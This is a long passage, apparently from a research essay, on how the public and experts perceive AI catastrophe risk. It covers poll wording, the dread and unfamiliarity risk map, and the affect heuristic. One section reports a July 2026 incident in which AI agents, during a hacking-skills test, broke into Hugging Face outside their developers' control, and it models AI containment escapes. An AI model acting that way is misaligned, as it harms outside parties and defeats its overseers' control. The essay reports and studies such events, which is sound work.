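The difference between 9% and 17% probably understates the effect of the list. Rethink Priorities notes that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each, which should have lowered every percentage in the YouGov poll. Climate change and pandemics were lower there, at 38% and 29%, but AI was nearly twice as high. Nuclear war was also higher, at 55%, but some people who typed their own answer had put only "war", which was counted separately. The polls were a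 year apart, but AI was often in the news during that year, which should have raised the later figure.

Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. Many people may never think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Others may already believe it but worry that saying so will look silly, until seeing AI on a pollster's list reassures them that it's an acceptable answer. The first group's answers are likely to be less stable, because these people form the belief on the spot.

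Neither figure measures how likely people think extinction from AI is. A respondent who gives it a 10% chance would leave it out if three other threats seemed worse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The results differ partly because the surveys were done two years apart and on different continents. But the Quinnipiac question also named the threat and asked only whether it was a concern, without making respondents choose between AI and climate change.

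### Wording effects among experts

Wording affects AI researchers' estimates too, even though they are better with numbers than most people. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. One covered future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another covered the same outcomes within the next 100 years. The median answer to both was 5%. The third had a median of 10%, although it covered only cases where the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

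The estimate for a disaster caused by losing control of AI should not be higher than the estimate for any disaster caused by AI, because the second includes the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to round to 5% or 10% and seldom say 7%. When the middle of the group falls between those two numbers, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Still, naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

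Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions encouraged baseless speculation because they didn't specify how extinction would happen. A more specific question might well meet his objection, but it could also produce higher estimates, as the loss-of-control version did.

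Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in the danger. Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

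The assumption does matter for the arithmetic. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, then the answer to the conditional question is 10%, but the chance of that disaster is 5%. A headline that drops the "if" would double the estimate. But the three extinction questions contain no such assumption, and their medians were still 5% or 10%, so this part of Dietterich's objection doesn't explain the headline figure. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and better wording wouldn't fix that. Grace replied to Scientific American that it's worth having at least one survey that establishes whether most AI researchers regard the danger as real.

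Wording changed the same researchers' forecasts of AI progress much more. Grace and colleagues reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable did not reach 50% until 2116. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the two dates should be much closer together.

Sometimes a question is clear to the people who write it, but the answers are misreported. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But it had asked the experts what percentage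 of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

Suppose that Priya, a member of the panel, thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't, because people disagree about such things. She should expect an average share of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26%. The most likely share is 10%. If she reads the question too quickly and gives her own probability, she will answer 20%. One belief can therefore produce three answers, and the institute can't tell which one each expert gave.

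Readers on an online forum spotted the discrepancy, and the institute corrected its report. In the corrected text of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the 23% is the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. The institute asked the question indirectly because it can poll the panel in 2030 and score everyone's prediction, whereas nobody could settle objectively whether progress had been "rapid". The 23% is therefore not the experts' estimate of how likely rapid progress is, which is what most readers want to know.

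## Dread and unfamiliarity

People dread nuclear war but think it relatively unlikely, as *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* points out. Researchers mostly study why some hazards frighten people more than others with the psychometric method, which grew out of surveys by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. The method maps hazards, and AI's place on the map might help explain why the public worries about AI more than experts do.

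### From ratings to a map

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could. The published ratings from the repeat study let readers follow the method step by step.

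Participants rank the hazards by the risk of dying from them. They give the least risky hazard a 10 and score the rest in proportion, so one that seems twenty times as risky gets 200. Some participants rank and score the hazards by their benefits instead. Everyone then rates each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five cover whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can protect them, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The other four cover how soon the harm occurs, how new the risk is, how precisely the people exposed to it understand it, and how precisely scientists understand it.

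The researchers then average the answers for each hazard. Below are the 2013 averages for two technologies that can expose people to radiation, with scales reversed where needed so that a higher number always means more of the quality named.

| Rating | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Uncontrollable | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 |
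| Fatal if something goes wrong | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Delayed in effect | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| New | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Overall risk (least risky hazard = 10) | 64 | 20 |

People think the risks of the two technologies are understood about equally well, but they are much more likely to picture an accident with one of them killing many people at once.

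Many of the nine scales overlap. Across the 30 hazards, the dread and fatality ratings had a correlation of 0.75 and the two knowledge ratings 0.85, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the nine scales with a few weighted sums, called factors. A computer chooses the first factor's weights to capture as much of the variation between hazards as possible, then chooses the second's to capture as much as possible of the rest while keeping the two factors uncorrelated. With each scale's variance set to 1, the total variance is 9. In 2013 the first factor accounted for 4.23 of that (47%) and the second for 3.31 (37%). A third would have added only 6%, so Fox-Glassman and Weber stopped at two.

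Researchers interpret a factor by its loadings, which are its correlations with each rating scale. One factor, which psychologists call dread risk, rose with gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, lack of control, fatality and lack of choice. The other, unknown risk, rose when a risk was new, poorly understood and delayed in its effects. The rating for gut-level dread had a loading of 0.90 on dread risk and −0.20 on unknown risk. The squares of these loadings add up to 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, so the two factors together account for 85% of the variation in that rating. Each hazard's scores on the two factors are its coordinates on the map.

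Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987) mapped 81 hazards by dread and unknown risk, using 18 characteristics. Nuclear power was high on both, while diagnostic X-rays were high on unknown risk but low on dread. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that some studies also find a third factor, the number of people exposed.

### What dread predicts

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared risk ratings of 30 hazards by members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service club, and 15 experts who worked in risk assessment. For the 25 hazards with technical estimates of annual deaths, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, against 0.62 for the League, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the club. The experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for deaths per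 year. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th and the League ranked them 22nd.

Ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain this, because League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of any hazard on the list. Their picture of a disastrous year set them apart. When asked how many times more people would die in such a year, almost 40% of respondents gave answers for nuclear power that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000.

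The US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in a given year. This risk adds 3,300 / 2,000,000, or about 0.0017, to the expected number of deaths per year. An analyst who counts annual deaths can therefore nearly ignore it, but someone who cares about how bad an accident could be will not, especially if they also doubt the government's odds.

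Dread and fatality ratings, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League's and the students' average risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

Slovic concluded in a 1987 article that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people generally think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Neither judgment is a probability estimate. Members of the League of Women Voters thought nuclear power would probably kill hardly anyone in the next year, but rated it the riskiest hazard on the list.

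In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts rated various AI scenarios as more likely but less risky than the public did. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people's overall judgement of AI followed the risks and benefits they saw, not how likely they thought each development was.

The link between dread and regulation looks weaker than it once did. In 1978 people wanted larger cuts in risk for the hazards they rated riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two halves of the sample. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance, although they had told participants that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, but the average participant considered that level of risk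 about right. Most of the 30 hazards had been regulated for decades by then, which may be why people saw less need for further regulation. AI has been regulated much less, so the 1978 result could still be the better guide for it.

Unfamiliarity also predicts perceived risk less well than its place on the map suggests. In 2013 dread raised a hazard's perceived risk, but unknown risk lowered it by about as much. This is probably because the familiar hazards on the list included deadly ones such as smoking, handguns and police work, while the unfamiliar ones included mild ones such as food colouring and preservatives. The result shows that unfamiliarity without dread frightens few people, not that people find unfamiliar things reassuring.

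### Where AI falls on the map

Writers on AI often assume that it scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity, but direct measurements are scarcer. For example, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts a large national sample of Americans into groups by their views of AI, assumes that AI is high in novelty and low in perceived controllability.

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards. They used nine scales much like the original ones, averaging five into a dread score and four into an unknown score. Generative AI had the highest unknown score, 4.50, well above the 3.56 for sharing information on social media. Its dread score, 4.39, ranked fourth, behind malware, identity theft and credential theft. Participants also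 rated overall risk from 1 to 7. Generative AI scored 3.94, above only browsing the internet, while credential theft scored 6.34.

Carbone and colleagues put AI in the high-dread, high-unknown part of their map, which covers only online hazards. The 2013 ratings allow a rough comparison with physical hazards. Averaging the nearest equivalents of the five dread scales gives 5.6 for nuclear power and 3.2 for X-rays, which puts generative AI about midway between them. On the four unknown scales, the closest match to AI among the 30 hazards is food colouring, at just under 4.5, and food colouring had one of the lowest overall risk scores on that list. The samples come from different countries and decades, and one of the dread scales isn't quite the same, so the decimals aren't reliable, but the workers in Carbone's study did not see generative AI as comparable to nuclear power.

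The questionnaire described generative AI as technology that produces original images, text and video, and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples, so respondents were not rating a catastrophe. Someone who uses ChatGPT to tidy up emails has no reason to think of mass death when asked whether the technology's consequences are fatal.

If a researcher did put AI catastrophe on the list, it would score high on dread partly by definition. It would be fatal and kill many people at once, so those two ratings would be near 7 whatever respondents felt. The ratings for control, choice, gut-level dread and scientific understanding would be more useful. A nurse might see an AI catastrophe as uncontrollable while an engineer at an AI company sees it as quite preventable, and that difference could explain part of the gap in concern.

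A larger project has the same limitation. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) narrowed 95 applications of AI to the 25 that Italian students knew best, then had participants rate these on social risk and social value, but not on dread or unfamiliarity. Participants rated medical uses, such as assisted surgery, as the riskiest. By keeping only familiar applications, the researchers removed most of the novelty and excluded any technology that doesn't exist yet.

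The high unknown score is relevant to the popular proposal to reduce fear of AI through education. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that a lack of education about AI is one of the main causes of the fear that it will take over, and suggest more education as part of the remedy, but they offer no new data for this. Slovic was sceptical of the same idea about nuclear power, because people's fears reflected things they cared about that the experts left out of their numbers.

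The Italian results give the education argument little support. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of ratings. In the group that rated its own cybersecurity expertise highest, AI still had an unknown score of 4.07, while no other hazard exceeded 2.93. Across the whole sample, people's ratings of how unknown AI is were almost uncorrelated with their ratings of how risky it is (−0.05). A single survey can't show what would happen if people learned more, but if unfamiliarity were driving the fear, the two ratings should rise together.

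The history of nuclear power is also discouraging. Between 1978 and 2013 it went from an outlier on unknown risk to tenth of the 30 hazards, but its overall risk score in 2013 was still second only to handguns.

### How much the method explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that the psychometric method explains much less of the variation in perceived risk than its founders reported. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that it accounts for only about a fifth. The founders' figures were higher mainly because they analysed averages.

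Suppose each person's dread rating for a hazard is the sum of a part everyone shares, with a variance of 1 across hazards, and a personal part with a variance of 3. Suppose their risk rating has the same shared part and an unrelated personal part, also with a variance of 3. Among individual answers, the correlation between dread and risk is 1/4, so dread explains about 6% of the variation in perceived risk. Averaging over 75 people shrinks the personal variance to 3/75 = 0.04 and raises the correlation to 1/1.04, or 0.96. Dread then seems to explain 92% of the variation, though it predicts individual answers no better than before.

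The Italian data fit Sjöberg's figure well. For generative AI, individuals' dread scores correlated with their overall risk ratings at 0.47, so dread explained 22% of the variation in ratings between people (0.47² ≈ 0.22). Unknown risk explained about 0.25%.

Whether averaging is a fault depends on the question. Averages suit a legislator who wants to know why the public tolerates X-rays but resists reactors, because answering that means comparing hazards. In 2013 the two factors explained 60% of the differences between hazards in average perceived risk. For AI, however, we mostly need to explain differences between people, including why one person is terrified and their neighbour isn't, and why the public and the experts disagree. A fifth is the better figure for that purpose. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that aggregate data lose individual variation and probably exaggerate how consistent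 each person's judgements are. Their participants agreed only moderately about which hazards were riskiest, scoring 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

It is also unclear whether dread leads people to judge AI dangerous or the reverse. Someone who has already decided that AI is dangerous will probably also rate it high on dread. The correlation would then reflect one opinion measured twice, and wouldn't explain where that opinion came from.

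*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?* (2001), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found only nine empirical studies and concluded that they gave little support to the idea that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Still, some cases seem to fit the common contrast between experts who count deaths and a public that feels dread. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes one from 1987, when experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution highest and indoor air pollution much lower.

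Their doubts also apply to *Rating the Risks*. Its 15 experts included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, and none can have been an expert on all 30 hazards. In later studies, the experts also differed from the public in sex, education and income, which are themselves linked to how risky people find things. A gap between the groups may therefore have little to do with expertise.

People trained in risk assessment may well have learned to define risk as expected deaths, which would explain the sharp difference between 0.92 and 0.62 or less. But that would be a professional habit of 15 people in the 1970s, and people who work on AI belong to a different profession with different habits. Their lower concern could also come as much from the personal benefits they expect from AI as from their knowledge.

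The 2013 replication found much the same pattern, which answers a third doubt, that the pattern was peculiar to Oregon in the 1970s. The 1978 and 2013 rankings of the 30 hazards had a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefits. The same two factors reappeared and accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine average ratings, compared with 80% the first time. Only 33 of the 75 participants rated risk, so the new risk scores for individual hazards are rough.

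### Accidents as signals

A partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it brought the American nuclear industry tighter regulation, heavy costs and lasting public opposition. Train crashes that kill dozens of people usually have no such effect. Slovic attributed the difference to what people learn from each accident. They already know roughly how often trains crash, so they learn little from another crash, but an accident in a new and poorly understood technology may be the first sign that its designers don't have it under control. He expected accidents to have the greatest signal value for hazards high in both dread and unknown risk.

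This reaction can be rational, because a signal can change a probability estimate as well as a feeling. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies can't contain their own systems. She puts the probability of a serious escape in any given year at 50% if they can't and 5% if they can. Then an escape happens. The chance of poor containment and an escape was 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance of good containment and an escape was 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. She should now put the chance that the companies can't contain their systems at 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53%. If she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% with poor containment and 0.1% with good containment, her overall estimate rises from about 0.5% to about 2.2%, even if the escape itself did little damage.

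Not every accident is treated this way, because most people learn of accidents through others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why events that experts consider minor can cause great public alarm and large economic losses. They argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public's response to a hazard. News coverage, campaigners and officials all contribute. An alarming event may not change public opinion if few people hear about it or if it reaches them as a technical story.

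An AI accident in July 2026 looks like a textbook signal. During a test of their hacking skills, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The technology was new, the agents had acted outside their developers' control, and the damage was small compared with what the event might foreshadow.

Polling offers only a weak test of the break-in's effect. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, about two months after the break-in, Americans' expectations of AI's effect on their daily lives had barely changed since March, so any effect on that general attitude was small or had faded. But an agent hacking a software platform has little bearing on people's daily lives, so this question is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. The poll's high figure for concern about human survival is more relevant, but it can't show a rise without results for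 the same question from before July. The poll also found that more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. That can't show a rise either, although a strong effect from the break-in should have pushed answers toward worry about agents.

A proper test would ask comparable samples the same question about catastrophe shortly before and shortly after an accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could come close. Its ninth wave, which asked about a deadly or very costly AI accident by 2050, closed on 10 June 2026, about a month before the break-in. If the institute repeats that question and the public's estimate has risen sharply while the experts' has stayed about the same, that would be decent evidence that the public took the break-in as a sign of worse to come.

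## Judging risk and benefit by feeling

Most hazards evoke feelings milder than dread. Someone may find solar panels vaguely pleasant and pesticides vaguely nasty. Psychologists call this quick sense that a thing is good or bad *affect*. Slovic and several colleagues proposed that people rely on it to judge the risks and benefits of something, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. If they are right, the public may be more concerned about AI than experts are partly because it likes AI less.

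### One feeling, two judgements

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things over a lifetime. Suppose a survey asks Daniel how risky nuclear power is. He pictures a cooling tower or an evacuated town and feels bad. He could weigh up past accidents, but it is quicker to answer from that feeling, so he says "very risky". When the survey asks how beneficial nuclear power is, he consults the same feeling and says "not very". A neighbour who feels good about nuclear power gives the opposite answers. Across many people, ratings of risk and benefit therefore move in opposite directions.

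In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together. Very useful things may be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things still in use are mostly useful. People, however, tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial. They see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and fairly low in benefit.

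Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this pattern in two ways and found it robust. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high. But feeling isn't the only possible explanation. Someone asked how risky antibiotics are might subtract the benefits and say "not very" because antibiotics do far more good than harm. Finucane and colleagues designed two experiments to tell these explanations apart.

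### Time pressure and one-sided information

If feeling is a shortcut, people should depend on it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate 23 hazards, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The researchers left cigarettes and solar power out of the analysis because their scores were so extreme. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other.

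This is weak evidence. Even if time pressure had no effect, a gap that large in the predicted direction would turn up about one time in twenty. The two groups of students also worked at similar speeds, averaging 4.4 seconds per rating with a time limit and 5.5 without one.

In the other experiment, a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student read only one kind of text, describing either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity that needs no imported oil, and did not mention safety. Reading it should not have changed the risk ratings of students who relied on evidence about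 risk, but students who judged by feeling should have liked nuclear power more and rated it safer.

Average ratings mostly moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After the low-risk text, the average risk rating for nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. For individual students, the texts shifted the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

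Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and preregistered the study, filing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. The table gives the average change in the rating each text did not discuss.

| Subject of the text | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
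|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Only the low-benefit text failed to have the predicted effect. People who read it lowered their benefit ratings but did not see the technology as riskier. Finucane and colleagues had found the same for two of their three technologies. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a technology's limited usefulness may be too dull to evoke much feeling. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous, because nobody would tolerate a technology that was both useless and dangerous.

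Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies themselves, so these results show that judgements of risk and benefit affect each other, but not that feeling is the reason. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Some readers may also have made sensible inferences from the texts. For example, the low-risk text on nuclear power mentions close federal regulation, and a reader could infer that the government would not regulate something useless so closely. The time-pressure experiment tested more directly whether people use a shortcut, but the replication did not include it.

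### When feeling displaces the numbers

Strong feeling can also lead people to give little weight to how likely an outcome is. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. Other students said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. Their median answers were $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance, less than one and a half times as much for a shock 99 times as likely.

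Psychologists have found that when possible outcomes evoke strong feelings, a rule that considers only how bad each outcome is often describes people's choices better than one that also weighs its probability.

The number of deaths can also matter surprisingly little. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and name a price based on how that image makes them feel. People can judge human lives in a similar way. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues reported in 1997 that people valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

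If the same applies to AI, a person who vividly imagines AI killing everyone may be about as worried at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 20, so convincing them that the risk is fifty times smaller would do little to calm them. Their concern may also be much the same whether they imagine the deaths of a tenth of humanity or of all of it. But the students in the shock experiment were told the probability and gave it little weight in their decision. The experiment therefore helps explain why a person's concern can depend so little on their probability estimate, but it is not evidence that strong feeling makes the estimate too high.

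### How experts and the public rate AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts for *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), since published in a journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). They contacted about 450 researchers through their own networks and lists of recent authors and speakers, and counted as experts those who reported at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field.

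The survey covered 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be). The researchers converted every rating to a scale from −100 to 100.

| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
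| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each rating was related to overall value. For the public, a risk rating 10 points higher went with an overall value 3.6 points lower, and a benefit rating 10 points higher went with an overall value 7.0 points higher, so risk had about half the weight of benefit. For the experts, the corresponding figures were 2.0 and 6.2 points, so risk had about a third of the weight.

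These different weights explain almost none of the gap in average value, which comes mainly from differences in how much risk and benefit the two groups see. The experts' overall value is roughly −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit. Putting the public's average ratings into that formula gives −10.1 − 6.8 − 3.2 = −20.1, almost exactly the public's actual score. Experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would probably have judged AI just as harshly.

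The weights also depend on the method of analysis. The figures of one half and one third come from comparing people with one another. When the researchers instead compared the 71 scenarios, risk had nearly the same weight in both groups (0.50 for the public and 0.48 for the experts). In each group, that was well over half the weight of benefit.

Participants answered quickly and probably relied a lot on feeling. Half finished within ten minutes, and each had at least 75 ratings to give, so a typical rating took less than eight seconds. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured gut reactions more than careful thought. This applies equally to the experts, who were slightly faster than the public. Someone who has chosen to work on AI probably likes it, and the affect heuristic would lead them to see more benefits and fewer risks.

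The scenario in which AI destroys humanity shows how hard these risk ratings are to interpret. Experts gave it a much worse overall value than the public did (−81 against −43), but they rated it less risky (31 against 42), probably because they thought it much less likely (−76 against −20). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their figures are rough. The public rated AI supervising people's private lives as a much greater risk, at 67, than AI destroying humanity. The public's average benefit rating for the end of humanity was −29 on a scale where −100 meant "useless", so some respondents can't have been thinking hard about the literal event.

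### A message about electricity

If people judge AI by an overall feeling, a message about one of its effects should also change their views of its other effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favourable text, an unfavourable text or nothing. The favourable text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The unfavourable one warned that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity each year as Ireland uses. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

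The favourable text raised people's ratings of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 29.4. The texts had only about a fifth as much effect on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged about 42 in the control group. The unfavourable text raised support by 5.4 points, and the favourable one lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues' abstract reports the 4.2-point fall as a finding, but chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff.

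The small effect fits a finding in *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which draws on surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers. The paper reports that the benefits people see in AI affect their attitudes to using it but not to governing it.

The unfavourable text also lowered people's ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points. A bad feeling about electricity bills and emissions may have spread to AI as a whole, but a reader could also have lowered the rating by reasoning that pollution harms humanity. The effects on what people expected AI to do to their own work and lives, about 6 points each, are harder to explain by reasoning, but they didn't hold when the researchers left out their control variables. The favourable text had no clear effect on any of the three ratings, perhaps because it was only about buildings.

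### Useful chatbots and the end of humanity

Many people find AI useful and still think it could destroy humanity, which fits poorly with the affect heuristic. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October. According to a blog article, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

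The 85% covers only chatbot users, so the two figures don't show how many people held both views. If users were as pessimistic as everyone else, at least 38% of them held both (85 + 53 − 100). The true share could be lower, because users tend to be more positive about AI. In March 2026, 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). The share was 62% among people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves. Good experiences may make AI seem less harmful, as the affect heuristic predicts, but people who dislike AI may also avoid it.

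People can hold both views without contradicting the heuristic if they think of chatbots and world-ending AI as separate things. That explanation works less well when a question covers AI as a whole. In a Gallup (2026) poll, 52% of American adults said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Some of them may see a lot of both, which the heuristic wouldn't predict for people with a single overall feeling about AI. The share who said AI does more harm than good also rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, although the tools had become more capable.

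The affect heuristic describes a tendency, so none of this refutes it. Even the public's correlation of −0.64 between risk and benefit leaves 59% of the variation in risk ratings unexplained (1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59), so many people can rate AI high on both.

The 53% is also hard to reconcile with the public's median estimate in 2022, a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Opinion may have shifted after ChatGPT, and the Yahoo/YouGov question was worded differently. People who have no number in mind may also answer "how likely?" based on how they feel about AI, choosing "somewhat likely" as an easy way to express unease. If so, some questions about probability actually measure concern.

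### Concern and probability estimates

Feelings about AI explain people's concern better than they explain their numerical estimates. In August 2025 the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* found that Americans' feelings about AI and experience with it mattered more to their views than demographic traits did. Optimistic people often worried less about risks to society. The Pew surveys fit this pattern, since far more experts than members of the public expected AI to benefit them personally, and far fewer were more concerned than excited about it.

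The evidence on probabilities is much thinner. Finucane's and Efendic's teams asked people how risky a technology was but did not ask for a percentage. The answers could reflect how bad an accident would be, how likely it is, or how much the person dislikes the technology. In Brauner's survey, members of the public who viewed AI more positively overall were no more or less likely to expect the scenarios to happen (a correlation of 0.04). But the scenarios included both good and bad developments, so someone who dislikes AI might expect more of the bad ones and fewer of the good ones, and the two would cancel out.

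In the 2026 panel, the public's median estimate of the probability of a deadly or very costly AI accident by 2050 was 35%, while the experts' was 62%. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that bad feeling inflates probabilities, because the public's estimate should then have been higher than the experts'. If feeling did raise the public's estimate, something else must have lowered it by more.

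Low expectations of AI could have lowered the public's estimate of catastrophe. In Brauner's survey, the public thought most of the scenarios less likely than the experts did, including plainly useful ones such as AI carrying out medical diagnoses (47 for the public, 79 for the experts). Someone who thinks AI is clumsy and overhyped may dislike it intensely and still doubt that anyone will trust it with a power grid by 2050.

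## Beliefs about how fast AI will advance

People's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe depend on how fast they think AI will advance and what they think would happen as a result. Two people who agree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be can still give different estimates if one of them doubts that anyone will build it soon.

### Splitting the estimate

In the ninth wave of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these answers:

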